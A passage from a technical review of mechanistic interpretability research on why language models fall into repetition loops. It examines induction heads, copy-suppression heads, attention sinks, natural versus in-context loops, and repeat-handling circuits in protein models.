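| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
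| JumpReLU | 62.0% | 3.4% | 0.884 |
| Top-K | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 |

The Qwen team's SAEs, like the Top-K SAEs here, keep a fixed number of the most active features. The models differ, so these percentages may not apply to Qwen3, but they are a reason to check whether its repetition features recur. GPT-2's features generally became more stable in later layers, which is somewhat encouraging for the features Yao and colleagues found in layers 9 and 11.

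The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE, only 2.2 percent of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 28.9 percent did after 50 million. The matching criterion was stricter because each feature needed its own match in both the encoder and the decoder. The SAEs trained on less data still reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that individual features are reproducible, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility whenever a study makes claims about single features.

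A convincing description of a feature doesn't guarantee that the feature reflects something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few features recurred, but written descriptions still predicted the activity of some features well.

A feature that doesn't recur across runs may still reflect something real in the model. The unstable features mostly had weak individual effects, but together they occupied similar subspaces from run to run. Suppose a model represents repetition in a three-dimensional space. One SAE might learn the three axes, while another learns the diagonal between them. The diagonal has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each axis, so it wouldn't count as a match, even though both SAEs describe the same space.

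If steering with a feature causes loops, the effect is a fact about the model, whether or not another SAE finds the same feature. But if the feature appears in only one SAE, there is little reason to treat it as a separate part of the model with its own function. Researchers could train several SAEs on the same layer, search each for repetition features, and test whether matching features have similar effects on loops. If the individual features didn't match but together spanned similar subspaces, researchers could steer and ablate the shared subspace instead.

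## Is looping a failure of in-context copying?

Ordinary in-context copying may be enough to cause looping, without any neuron or feature dedicated to it. Induction heads copy earlier text because copying usually helps a model predict what comes next. Each repetition adds another match for them to copy from, so copying turns into a loop if nothing in the model stops it.

A simplified calculation shows how each copy could strengthen the next one even if the heads themselves never change. Suppose a loop has a cycle of k tokens and m other tokens came before it. An induction head gives each matching token w times as much weight as any other token. After n copies, the share of its attention on matching tokens is

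share = nw / (nw + n(k − 1) + m).

With w = 20, k = 10 and m = 100, the share is 0.16 after one copy, 0.41 after five and 0.59 after twenty. It can't rise above 0.69, because each cycle also adds nine tokens that don't match. As the share rises, the head adds more to the logit of the token that continues the loop.

If this hypothesis is right, induction heads should have more influence on the output during a loop than in ordinary text. Weakening them, or blocking their attention to the earlier copies, should end the loop. A model that learned to copy less during training should also loop less. And the model should contain little that counteracts copying, since otherwise the loop would stop.

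### Do induction heads dominate the output?

*Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for the hypothesis. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied translation.) The paper was posted in May 2025, and its first author withdrew it that December, giving only the reason "Need to be refined", so we don't know whether the group found a specific error. Its results deserve less trust than those of a paper that has not been withdrawn.

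The induction heads were identified using activation patching on artificial copying tasks. A researcher runs a model on two different inputs, inserts one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. Patching a head that matters for copying should change the output a lot.

They then measured the "toxicity" of these heads, which is how much they dominate the logits relative to the other attention heads. If the induction heads added 6 to the logit of the next token and all other heads together added 2, the induction heads would account for three quarters of the total. This share, the toxicity ratio, rose while the model was repeating itself and stayed low on ordinary benchmarks.

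The hypothesis predicts this result, but benchmark questions are a weak comparison because they usually need little copying. Wang and colleagues selected the heads for their role in copying, so we would expect them to contribute more whenever a model copies, including when it correctly quotes a long passage. The requested repetition in the ten-copy experiment would be a better comparison. If the ratio were just as high there, dominance by induction heads couldn't explain why a loop continues.

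The loops came from prompts that ask the model to repeat a word, up to 512 times. Most of that repetition was requested, and only the extra copies are a loop. These prompts test whether a model can keep count and stop, so we may learn little from them about loops that arise unprompted. The mathematical arguments for the theory are also informal.

### Weakening the heads as the text grows

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues divide the output o of each induction head by a number that grows slowly with the generation step t:

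o′ = o / log(t + c).

With natural logarithms and c = 2, a head keeps 40 percent of its output at step 10, 22 percent at step 100 and 16 percent at step 512. The constant c mainly affects the early steps. If c is too small, the method doesn't suppress enough repetition, and if it is too large, it damages in-context learning. At c = 0 the formula breaks down, because log(1) is zero. Wang and colleagues call c = 2 the best value in their discussion but c = 10 the best in their list of compared settings.

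The formula depends only on t, so it weakens the heads whether or not the text is repeating. Copying a name or a line of code late in a long document may depend on these heads, which by then have lost most of their strength. A correction based on the toxicity ratio would fit the theory better.

The evidence that the method works is also shaky. The paper claims that the counts were accurate, but one average it reports is 118.9 tokens where the prompt asked for 512 repetitions. To check quality, the paper reports the perplexity of text generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was 2.21 with the heads unchanged, 2.25 with logarithmic descaling and 2.31 with the heads' output halved. The differences are small, but perplexity is the wrong measure here because looping text is extremely predictable, so a model that loops can have very low perplexity.

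### Hiding the earlier copies

If attention to earlier copies sustains a loop, preventing the model from attending to those copies should stop it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *LoopGuard*, using long prompts designed to cause loops, such as requests to extract data in a strict format or to keep correcting and expanding a draft. They report that during a loop, some attention heads lock onto a narrow stretch of recent text.

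They also explain why such a pattern can be stable. In many models, the score that decides how much a head attends from position t to position i depends on the contents of the two positions and the distance between them. If the text repeats every P tokens, both positions have nearly the same contents as they did one cycle earlier, and the distance is the same. So

score(t, i) ≈ score(t − P, i − P),

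and the head attends in nearly the same way in every cycle. The argument assumes that the model's internal vectors already repeat, so it explains how a loop persists and leaves open how it starts.

Their remedy removes entries from the key-value cache, where a model stores the information from earlier tokens that its attention heads use. When the output has been repetitive for long enough, the program deletes the entries for the repeated passage. It keeps the opening of the prompt, a sparse sample of the older text and some recent tokens. The share of runs that looped fell by more than 90 percentage points.

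This is good evidence that these loops depend on the model's access to earlier copies of the repeated text. It doesn't show that induction heads are responsible, because deleting the entries hides the copies from every attention head. The deletion also changes much else in the context, so deleting an equal number of entries elsewhere would have been a useful control.

Xu, Wu and colleagues say that reusing the key-value cache stabilizes the loop. That can't be true of a cache that keeps every token, since it gives the same result as recomputing. The claim is plausible for systems that save memory by discarding the tokens that receive the least attention. Repeated tokens receive a lot of attention in a loop, so such a system may keep them and discard the varied text that could help the model leave the loop.

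### Training a model to copy less

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the hypothesis differently, by changing how a model learns. They trained models with about a billion parameters on the same data, with and without a method called HAPAX. Training normally adjusts a model according to how well it predicts every token. HAPAX ignores a token if it and the token before it appeared together earlier in the text, since an induction head could have predicted it. This excluded 31.7 percent of all tokens, which shows how often copying helps in ordinary text.

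The HAPAX model developed fewer and weaker induction heads. Şahin and colleagues tested copying by giving the models a sequence of random tokens, repeating all but the last token, and checking whether the model predicted that token. After 5,000 training steps, the normal model was right 93.7 percent of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3 percent. A third model, whose training ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, scored 93.5 percent, so having less training signal can't explain the drop. The HAPAX model also copied less when it generated text.

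The last result fits the hypothesis, but HAPAX also penalizes copying, in addition to removing the reward for it. For example, in "the cat sat and the cat ran", training ignores the second "cat" because "the cat" has appeared before. It still counts "ran", where copying would give the wrong answer, "sat". Whenever HAPAX keeps a token whose preceding word has occurred before, copying what followed that word is a mistake. The model therefore learns to avoid copying, which may be why it repeats itself less. Şahin and colleagues see a sign of this avoidance in natural text, where the model became worse at completing a repeated passage as training went on.

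A rival explanation is that models loop because their training text is repetitive. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes the best evidence for it, a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained GPT-2 on datasets that differed in how repetitive they were, and the more repetitive datasets produced more repetitive models. This result is compatible with the copying hypothesis. Repetition is what makes copying useful for predicting text, so repetitive data could cause looping by strengthening the copying heads.

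### Repetition with almost nothing to copy

Vera Zúñiga compared 17 models in a setting that leaves very little to copy. Each model was given only the last two tokens, chose the most probable next one, and moved on by one token. The runs started from 96 random pairs. In eight of the models, at least 30 percent of runs ended on a token that the model repeated forever, and most of these runs reached one particular token.

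A model with only two tokens of context can't copy from an earlier sentence, so a tendency to predict the same token again can sometimes be enough to cause repetition. Copying may still play a small part, because two identical tokens already form a pattern.

The training data didn't determine which models behaved this way. Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are similar in size and were trained on the same text, but 43 percent of Pythia-160M's runs ended on a self-repeating token, compared with only 5 percent of GPT-Neo-125M's. Larger GPT-Neo models often reached the same token as Pythia, a line break, but didn't keep repeating it.

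These results don't carry over directly to ordinary loops. With 16 tokens of context, the share of runs that ended this way fell to zero in four of the six models. The experiment shows that repetition has more than one possible source, but it gives little evidence about which source matters when a model has its full context.

### The parts of a model that counteract copying

Other attention heads can counteract induction heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that mainly prevents copying. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. This head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

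When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this behavior, it kept 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the head worked against the repetition more strongly than any other head in the model. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in Pythia models.

GPT-2 has attention heads that suppress copying, but they may be too weak to prevent loops. In a task where the model had to copy the right name from earlier in a sentence, these heads lowered that name's logit without changing the model's top choice. McDougall and colleagues studied single predictions and didn't test whether the heads slow down loops. A simple experiment would be to switch them off just before a loop usually begins and count how many more loops follow.

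These heads also make ablation results harder to read. When McDougall and colleagues removed the heads that copy the name, the suppressing heads lowered the name's logit less because there was less copying to suppress. This accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair in that task. An experiment that switches off induction heads could therefore underestimate how much they contribute to a loop.

Entropy neurons also limit a model's confidence when text repeats. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* reports an experiment in which GPT-2 small read a passage twice. Capping one of these neurons at its average activation from the first copy reduced entropy on the second by up to 70 percent, making the model even more certain of its predictions.

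The induction heads that continue a repeated passage also activate this neuron, which lowers the model's confidence in the passage. When the researchers forced the three strongest induction heads to attend only to the first token of the text, where heads often attend when they are inactive, the neuron's activation dropped almost to its level during the first copy.

However, the neuron can't stop a loop under greedy decoding. It lengthens the residual stream vector in directions that have little effect on the logits, so when the model rescales the vector before the final matrix, all the logits shrink together. Suppose the repeated token has a logit of 4 and its only rival has 2. Halving both lowers the repeated token's probability from 0.88 to 0.73, but greedy decoding still picks it. The neuron helps much more under sampling. If the probability of every token in a repeated 10-token sentence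 fell from 0.88 to 0.73, the chance of repeating the whole sentence would fall from about 28 percent to 4 percent.

Induction heads may also be selective about when they copy. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined such heads in Llama-2-7B on sentences where repeating a country can make sense because the phrase presents two separate choices. The heads attended strongly to the earlier mention when the context called for repeating it, but not in a control. So something in the context seems to regulate when these heads copy, and a loop might begin when that regulation fails.

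Together, these findings suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which a loop occurs when copying outweighs the parts of the model that restrain it. This version is more plausible but harder to test, because almost any loop fits it unless researchers measure both the copying and the restraint.

### Do repetition neurons follow the induction heads?

Hiraoka and Inui found a clear match between the layers containing repetition neurons and those containing induction heads only in Gemma-2B. If induction heads drive loops, one might expect repetition neurons to appear near them in the other models too.

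Even in that model, the largest group of induction heads is in layer 14 of 18, while the largest group of repetition neurons is in layer 18. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, some early peaks in repetition neurons instead match peaks in self-finding heads, which attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons and heads interact but have distinct roles.

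The mismatch in layers is only weak evidence against the copying hypothesis. A neuron in layer 18 could respond to what a head in layer 14 has added to the residual stream. We would expect the neurons to come later if they pass on a signal from the heads. A match between layers would prove little either, since two components in the same layer may be unrelated.

The experiment on entropy neurons shows how to settle this. Researchers could switch off the induction heads during a natural loop and see whether the repetition neurons become less active. If they did, the neurons would be part of the copying process. If they stayed active, they would have to get their signal from somewhere else. (The follow-up to Hiraoka and Inui's study instead removed both groups together, which almost destroyed the model's ability to recognize patterns.)

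### More repetition without induction heads

In an informal experiment, an independent researcher switched off the six strongest induction heads in GPT-2 small, and its output became more repetitive, which the simple hypothesis doesn't predict. The rate at which tokens recurred within short windows of text rose by 0.31, while switching off other heads, chosen at random, changed it by −0.02. The increase was smaller in GPT-2 Medium.

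For example, after "The capital of India is", the original model's most probable next word was "home". Without the induction heads, it was "India", which repeats a word from the prompt but isn't a loop. The measure counts any token that recurs nearby, so it can rise even if the model never enters a fixed cycle.

Repetition was highest with about four heads switched off and declined as more were removed. The researcher suggests that removing too many heads makes the output so random that it stops repeating. Restoring the heads' original outputs removed 97 percent of the increase in repetition, but because this undoes the ablation, it only confirms that the ablation caused the increase.

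This result could still fit the copying hypothesis in several ways. Induction heads bring in specific words from earlier in the text, and without them a small model may fall back on whatever word is most prominent. Some of the six heads may also have suppressed copying, so removing them would increase it. And the remaining attention heads could still copy, perhaps less selectively. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that removing induction heads doesn't necessarily reduce repetition.

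The next step is to repeat the experiment on natural loops. Researchers would let a model enter a loop, switch off its induction heads after the second copy, and count how many loops continue, as Hiraoka and Inui did with neurons. If loops became less common while nearby repeated words became more common, that would mean the two kinds of repetition have different causes.

### When a model fails to keep repeating

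Models can also fail in the opposite way. A model asked to repeat a single word many times may do so for a while and then drift into unrelated text. This shouldn't happen if each copy only made the next more certain.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Sinks seem to absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere, and they help models write fluently.

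To create the sink, a model has to identify the first token. In LLaMA-2, heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself, which gives it a distinctive attention output. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to that output by adding very large values to the token's residual stream. Later layers then attend strongly to the first token.

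When one word repeats many times, an attention head's output is almost the same as if that word were the first and only token in the text. This is because the head outputs a weighted average of its inputs, and the average of many identical items is the same as a single item. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over a five-token instruction and the copies that follow. The instruction gets half of the attention after five copies, but only 1 percent after 495.

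Yona and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the number of copies grows, the model's representation of the last copy approaches its representation of the word on its own. The neurons that mark the first token then respond to the repeated words too, so the model treats many of them as attention sinks, which disrupts its normal processing. By then, the instruction to repeat the word also contributes almost nothing to the average.

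Ablation supports this explanation. Setting the responsible neurons to zero removed the unusually large values from both the first token and the repeated ones. In one example, keeping such a neuron at its normal level let the model continue repeating "company".

The number of copies needed to produce a sink ranged from 450 in LLaMA-1 to 4,000 in Llama 3. Some words never produced one in LLaMA-2, and the way its first layer recognizes the first token was specific to that model, so other causes may contribute.

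This failure places only a narrow limit on the copying hypothesis. The proof covers a single repeated token, whereas a looping sentence gives the first layer a mixture of different tokens. Most of the loops in these studies are also far too short for it to occur. Mahaut and Franzon, for example, stopped their models after 300 tokens. But because of this failure, a very long one-word loop may end even though the model hasn't detected a problem.

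A model that unintentionally stops copying can fall into another loop instead of returning to normal text. In one example, a model that had been repeating "poem" moved on to "poems", "poetry" and "rhymes", then got stuck on "rhyming". In another, it began an essay about the United States in the 19th century and was soon repeating whole sentences from it.

The requests that Wang and colleagues used to study looping are therefore a poor choice for long outputs. If asked for 512 copies of a word, one model might run past the limit because it keeps copying, while another might stop early because an attention sink disrupts the copying. A token count would not distinguish these two failures.

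### What counts as an induction head?

Some of the disagreement could arise because the studies examined different heads. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that attends to the right token (which they call prefix matching) and raises that token's logit. Other studies use only one of these criteria, or a different test.

| Study | Text used to find the heads | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
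| Olsson and colleagues | Repeated random tokens | Attends to the token that would continue the pattern, and raises its logit |
| *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* | Prefix-matching test from Olsson and colleagues | Among the three highest scores for attention |
| Şahin and colleagues | Repeated random tokens | High average attention to the token that would continue the pattern |
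| Hiraoka and Inui | The model's own loops | More than 0.5 of its attention on tokens that would continue the loop |
| Wang and colleagues | Artificial copying tasks | Large effect on the output in activation patching |
| *France or Spain or Germany or France* | Sentences to repeat | Large causal effect on the repetition |

Şahin and colleagues give the usual formula for prefix matching. The model reads s random tokens followed by the first s − 1 of them again. If A(t, i) is the attention from position t to position i, the head's score is

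score = (1 / (s − 1)) Σ A(s + i, i + 1), for i from 1 to s − 1.

In the sequence a b c d a b c, the second a is at position 5 and should attend to the b at position 2. The second b should attend to the c at position 3, and the second c to the d at position 4. If a head puts weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on these three tokens, its score is 0.6.

This score measures which tokens a head attends to, but not how the head affects the output. A suppressing head can attend to the same token as an induction head but lower that token's logit. Olsson and colleagues' second requirement would exclude such a head, but a test based on attention alone would count it as an induction head. Ablating a group that contains both kinds could increase or decrease repetition, depending on which kind has the stronger effect.

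Hiraoka and Inui's test has the advantage of using real loops, but a head can pass it more easily when the cycle is short. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the repeated text puts a tenth of it on the right tokens if the cycle is ten tokens long, and half if the cycle is two tokens long. If a single token repeats, every copy is a correct target, so almost any head that attends to the loop will pass. Comparing each head with one that spreads its attention evenly would fix the problem.

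Causal tests suit this question better because they measure whether a head affects the output. But a head that matters for copying random tokens may not be the one that sustains a natural loop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism behind induction becomes more complex in larger models, where many more heads and feed-forward networks can take part.

Models may also copy in more than one way. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy word meanings. The two kinds work in parallel, and the meaning-copying heads also help with translation and looser forms of copying. Random tokens have no meaning to copy, so a test that uses them will mostly find the token-copying heads. Switching off only those heads could leave a model looping in paraphrases.

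## Do all loops come from the same mechanism?

Two loops made of the same words can have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon looked for such differences by getting a model to produce the same repeated sequence in two ways. In the "natural" condition, the model continues a piece of human-written text and falls into a loop on its own. In the "ICL" condition, the prompt contains the looping sequence twice, and the model continues the repetition.

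Copying from context explains the ICL loops almost by definition. It's less clear that copying explains the natural loops, because the model has no complete passage to copy until it has written one.

### The same words after two different prompts

One of the human-written texts is a line from a download page, "Justice League Doom Movie 720p HD Free Download". Under greedy decoding, the model continued it with "Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download" and repeated that line. When Mahaut and Franzon used the Mortal Kombat line for the ICL prompt, the model produced the same loop.

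This design keeps the output identical in both conditions, so a head that simply responds to the word "Download" will respond in both and can't account for a difference between them. Comparisons of looping text with ordinary text usually can't rule out heads that respond to particular words, because the words differ too.

The text before the loop still differs, so an internal difference could mean either that the model has two mechanisms or that one mechanism is working on two different inputs. The natural prompts also contain material to copy. In the Mortal Kombat loop, the model copies "720p HD Free Download" from the Justice League line and changes only the title.

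Mahaut and Franzon ran the main experiment on Pythia-1.4B and smaller versions of it on two other Pythia models.

| Model | Human-written texts | Loops after human text | Loops after the repeated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,000 | 98.9% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16,000 | 82.5% | 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 83.1% | 100% |

They take these rates as confirmation that smaller models loop more. The 70M model does loop more, but the two larger models loop about equally often. With 1,000 texts, the 0.6-point difference between them is well within chance. The repeating cycles were typically about 25 tokens long, except in the smallest model, where most were very short.

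### How confident the model is

After human text, Pythia-1.4B put most of the probability on one token from the early cycles onward. In the ICL condition, its confidence started low and rose around the second cycle. The other two models showed the same trends, with a sharper rise in probability and a faster drop in entropy in the larger models. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the model draws on the broad context in natural loops, whereas in the ICL condition it must first collect enough repeated structure to trigger a copying procedure.

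The low starting confidence in the ICL condition is surprising at first, because Xu and colleagues found that each copy in the context makes the next one more probable. A model that has read two copies should therefore be more confident than one that has read none.

How the cycles are counted could explain this. Suppose the first cycle in the ICL condition is the first copy in the prompt. Nothing comes before it, so the model can't predict a line about Mortal Kombat, and its confidence has to be low. Its confidence would rise at the second copy, as Mahaut and Franzon observed. In the natural condition, greedy decoding chose the most probable token at each step of the first cycle, so the model's confidence is bound to be higher.

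If they counted this way, the confidence gap would appear even if one mechanism sustained both kinds of loop. A fairer test would place the same human text before both kinds and compare them only where the context holds the same number of copies.

### Which attention heads favor the next token of the loop

The second comparison uses a readout of what each attention head contributes to the logits. A researcher applies the final matrix to the vector that one head adds to the residual stream:

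contribution of head h to token t = o(h) · w(t),

where o(h) is the head's output, after the usual rescaling, and w(t) is the row of the final matrix for token t. If o(h) = (2, 1) and w(t) = (3, −1), the head adds 5 to the token's logit. A negative result means that the head works against the token. A readout of this kind leaves the model unchanged.

In Pythia-1.4B, L4H4 (head 4 in layer 4) and L9H9 stood out in both conditions. Two other heads, L8H12 and L10H2, each stood out in only one. In natural loops, many heads across the network contributed from early on, while in ICL loops most of the contribution came from a few heads.

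In the ICL condition, some heads also worked against the repetition, and their effect grew stronger as the text went on. Mahaut and Franzon suggest these heads may be suppressing competing continuations, but they leave the question open. Copy-suppressing heads like the one McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 small would produce the same pattern.

The November 2025 version of the paper adds that the heads behind ICL repetition specialize gradually during training, while natural repetition appears early and has no defined circuit. In natural loops, the heads attend disproportionately to low-information tokens. Mahaut and Franzon interpret this as a fallback when the model can't retrieve anything relevant. But these tokens may just be attention sinks, so the pattern could also mean that many heads are idle during a natural loop and something else sustains it.

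Averaging could also explain why natural loops seem to depend on many heads and ICL loops on few. If each of ten natural loops depended on a different single head, each head would contribute a tenth of the average effect, making the cause look diffuse. The ICL prompts all have the same format, so the same heads would stand out each time. This explanation is plausible because Lazaridis and colleagues found that even two loops from the same prompt had few of their most influential neurons in common. Counting how many heads it takes to explain most of the effect within each loop would show whether averaging produces the contrast.

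### What the readout can't establish

Mahaut and Franzon didn't switch off any of these heads, so the evidence for two mechanisms is correlational. The readout captures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so a head that sustains the loop by activating a neuron in a later layer could have a measured contribution near zero.

Removing a head with a large contribution may also have little effect. Rushing (2024) found self-repair after attention heads were removed across many later layers in several models, including Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. The amount of self-repair varied from head to head, so ranking heads by readout can give a different order than ranking them by the effect of removal.

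Different heads can also share a mechanism. Saanum (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and examined the induction heads in layer 15. One head attended mostly to the latest earlier copy, while another spread its attention about equally over all of them. Both heads copy, but changing the number or spacing of the copies would affect them differently. L8H12 and L10H2 could likewise both be copying heads that differ in how they distribute attention over earlier copies.

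Researchers could test the claim by ablating L8H12 in both conditions and counting the remaining loops, then doing the same with L10H2 and with random heads from the same layers. If one head mattered only for natural loops and the other only for ICL loops, it would be hard to argue that a single mechanism produces both. If removing L4H4 and L9H9 stopped both kinds, the shared heads would matter more than the ones that differ.

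The other two models add little support for this difference. In Pythia-70M, the same two heads dominated in both conditions, and their contribution always jumped at the second cycle. Mahaut and Franzon conclude that the mechanisms may be more alike in small models. Pythia-6.9B resembled the 1.4B model, with hints of a diffuse pattern after human text and a sparse one after the repeated prompt. But they ran it at reduced numerical precision to save memory, and they caution that this could have distorted the results for the heads. The clear difference therefore comes only from Pythia-1.4B, which was released in 2023 and is much less capable than current models.

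### How each kind of loop responds to sampling

For the third comparison, Mahaut and Franzon replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling. They varied p and the number of cycles already in the context when sampling began. They recorded how many outputs still repeated, and used ROUGE-L to measure how closely the repeated text matched the greedy version. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. It is 1 for identical texts, and 0.6 for two ten-word texts whose longest shared series is six words.

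With p below 0.5, nearly all outputs still repeated, but often they repeated something other than the greedy loop. When the context held few cycles, the similarity to the greedy loop was below 0.5 in both conditions and below 0.25 after human text. With more cycles, the ICL outputs returned to the greedy loop even at high p, while the natural outputs kept varying.

The Justice League prompt illustrates the difference:

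| p | After human text | After the repeated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | Repeats the Mortal Kombat line | Repeats the Mortal Kombat line |
| 0.2 | Repeats the Justice League line | Same |
| 0.6 | A sentence about the first DC Comics film with a strong female lead | Same |
| 1.0 | No repetition; a line about *Sonic Boom* | Same |

Top-p sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding whenever the top token alone has a probability of at least p. In the row for p = 0.2, the output differs from the greedy output at the first word, so the top token there must have had a probability below 0.2. The model's probability was therefore spread over several tokens before any loop had started.

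Part of the variation in natural loops comes from the choice of what to repeat, which an ICL prompt makes in advance. That variation is weak evidence about what keeps a loop going. Top-p sampling fails against established loops because once every token in the cycle has a probability above p, sampling can't select anything else.

The results with several cycles in the context are better evidence, because both conditions then have a loop to continue. But the natural context also contains the human text, which the model can copy instead of the loop, as it did at p = 0.2. More variation could therefore come from a richer context rather than a different process.

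Mahaut and Franzon also describe this comparison somewhat inconsistently. They write that sampling barely changes the amount of repetition in the natural condition, but also that natural outputs repeat less often. For the ICL condition, they report that outputs closely match the greedy loop, but in their discussion they write that sampling changes the repeated tokens while the pattern persists. The number of cycles in the context may explain some of this.

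### Different beginnings, perhaps the same continuation

The differences shrink as a loop goes on. After a few cycles, confidence is high in both conditions, and in natural loops the activity of the heads levels off or declines. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the model may be shifting to relying on local information as repeated text fills the context. On this view, a natural loop begins differently but continues as ordinary copying.

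This would fit the limits of induction heads, which can extend a repetition but can't produce the first copy of something new. It would also fit Vera Zúñiga's finding that some models repeat a token when they have almost nothing to copy from. The evidence from attention heads is too weak to establish two separate mechanisms, but it is reasonable to treat the start of a loop and its continuation as separate problems.

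This distinction affects how to interpret other experiments. The prompts that Yao and colleagues used to choose layers, such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack", resemble the ICL condition. If the two kinds of loop converge, components found this way could help stop an established loop but have no effect on whether one starts. Hiraoka and Inui used natural loops and measured the 30 tokens from the start of the second copy. With a 25-token cycle, that window covers little more than one repetition, so the neurons they found may be involved in the transition between the two stages.

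### One mechanism for exact and inexact repeats in proteins

A related question is whether a model needs a separate mechanism for inexact repetition, as when Gemma kept returning to Volans in a list of constellations while the entry number changed on every line. The most detailed evidence on inexact repeats comes from models of proteins.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. Many proteins contain the same segment more than once, and mutations gradually turn these exact repeats into approximate ones. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how two such models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, use these repeats. They hid one amino acid in one copy of a segment that occurs twice and had the model fill it in.

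| Type of repeat | ESM-3 accuracy | ESM-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences with two identical segments | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Natural proteins with two identical segments | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Natural proteins whose segments differ in up to half of their positions | 79.0% | 79.7% |

They then searched for a circuit, meaning a small set of attention heads and feed-forward networks that can do most of the task. For each sequence they made an altered version, replacing every amino acid in the intact copy with a similar one. This takes away the information the model needs. Next they ranked the components using an approximate form of activation patching between the two versions. To test a circuit, they kept its components at their original values, set everything else to the altered values, and calculated

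F = (L_circuit − L_altered) / (L_full − L_altered),

where L is the average log probability of the correct amino acid. With invented values of −0.2 for the full model, −2.2 for the altered one and −0.5 for the circuit, F is 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85, the level that Pomerants and colleagues require.

About 14 percent of ESM-3's components were enough for exact repeats and about 17 percent for approximate ones. The circuit for approximate repeats contained most of the components of the two circuits for exact repeats, and it worked on exact repeats at least as well as they did. Those two circuits did not fully recover performance on approximate repeats. The larger circuit has some advantage from its size alone, but the overlap is still good evidence of a common core. Unlike Mahaut and Franzon's readout, this evidence comes from an intervention.

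### How the protein models find the matching position

The first of three stages in ESM-3's computation takes place in the early layers, where some attention heads attend to positions at a fixed distance, such as three places to the left, and neurons detect which amino acid is at each position. Some of these neurons respond to a group of amino acids that readily replace one another in evolution, such as isoleucine and valine. Together, the heads and neurons give each position a description of its surroundings that still holds after a few mutations.

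In the middle layers, induction heads attend from the hidden position to its counterpart in the other copy and promote the amino acid there. Only seven of the 149 attention heads that reliably belonged to the circuit for approximate repeats were induction heads. Of the rest, 99 tracked fixed distances and 43 favored particular amino acids. The input had almost no direct influence on the seven induction heads, which suggests that they depend on the descriptions built in earlier layers. In the final layers, the feed-forward networks adjust the prediction.

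Pomerants and colleagues also found neurons that are more active inside repeated segments, in roughly the same layers as the induction heads. These neurons often worked against copying by lowering the probability of the correct amino acid. The repetition neurons that Hiraoka and Inui found in text models promoted repetition on balance, since zeroing them stopped some loops. The evidence that the neurons Pomerants and colleagues found inhibit copying comes from estimated importance scores, and a separate ablation would make it more certain. Still, the contrast is another reason not to infer a neuron's effect on the output from its activity in repeated text.

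### Why the result may not carry over to text

The protein study doesn't contradict Mahaut and Franzon, because it doesn't test an equivalent of their natural condition. Its input already contains both copies, as in their ICL condition, and the researchers vary only how closely the copies match.

The models also never loop in this task. ESM-3 and ESM-C are encoders, which read the whole sequence at once, including the part after the gap, and fill in a single position. They don't take their own predictions as input, so one copy can't make the next more likely. The segment occurs exactly twice, and copying is always the right answer. Pomerants and colleagues analyzed only the cases that the model got right. They describe a circuit for benign repetition, which can't explain why a text model fails to stop.

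Even in the approximate repeats, the hidden amino acid is always one that the two copies share, next to a position where they differ. The model has to recognize an imperfect match, but it never has to write a variation. This task resembles the Volans list, but it is a poor stand-in for a loop in which every sentence restates the same claim in new words.

*Induction Meets Biology* lists repetitive output from protein models among the problems its findings may help address. Another group studied this failure at the same time and proposed using steering to fix it. To connect the two lines of work, researchers could test whether the seven induction heads, or their counterparts in a model that writes proteins token by token, become more influential when the output becomes repetitive.

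*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* finds separate heads for copying tokens and copying meaning, which suggests that exact and approximate repetition use more separate mechanisms in text than in proteins. Amino acids that substitute for one another form small, fixed groups, so a few neurons can represent their similarity. Two sentences can make the same point without sharing any words, so matching them may require heads that exact copying doesn't need.

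## What does suppressing repetition cost in-context learning?

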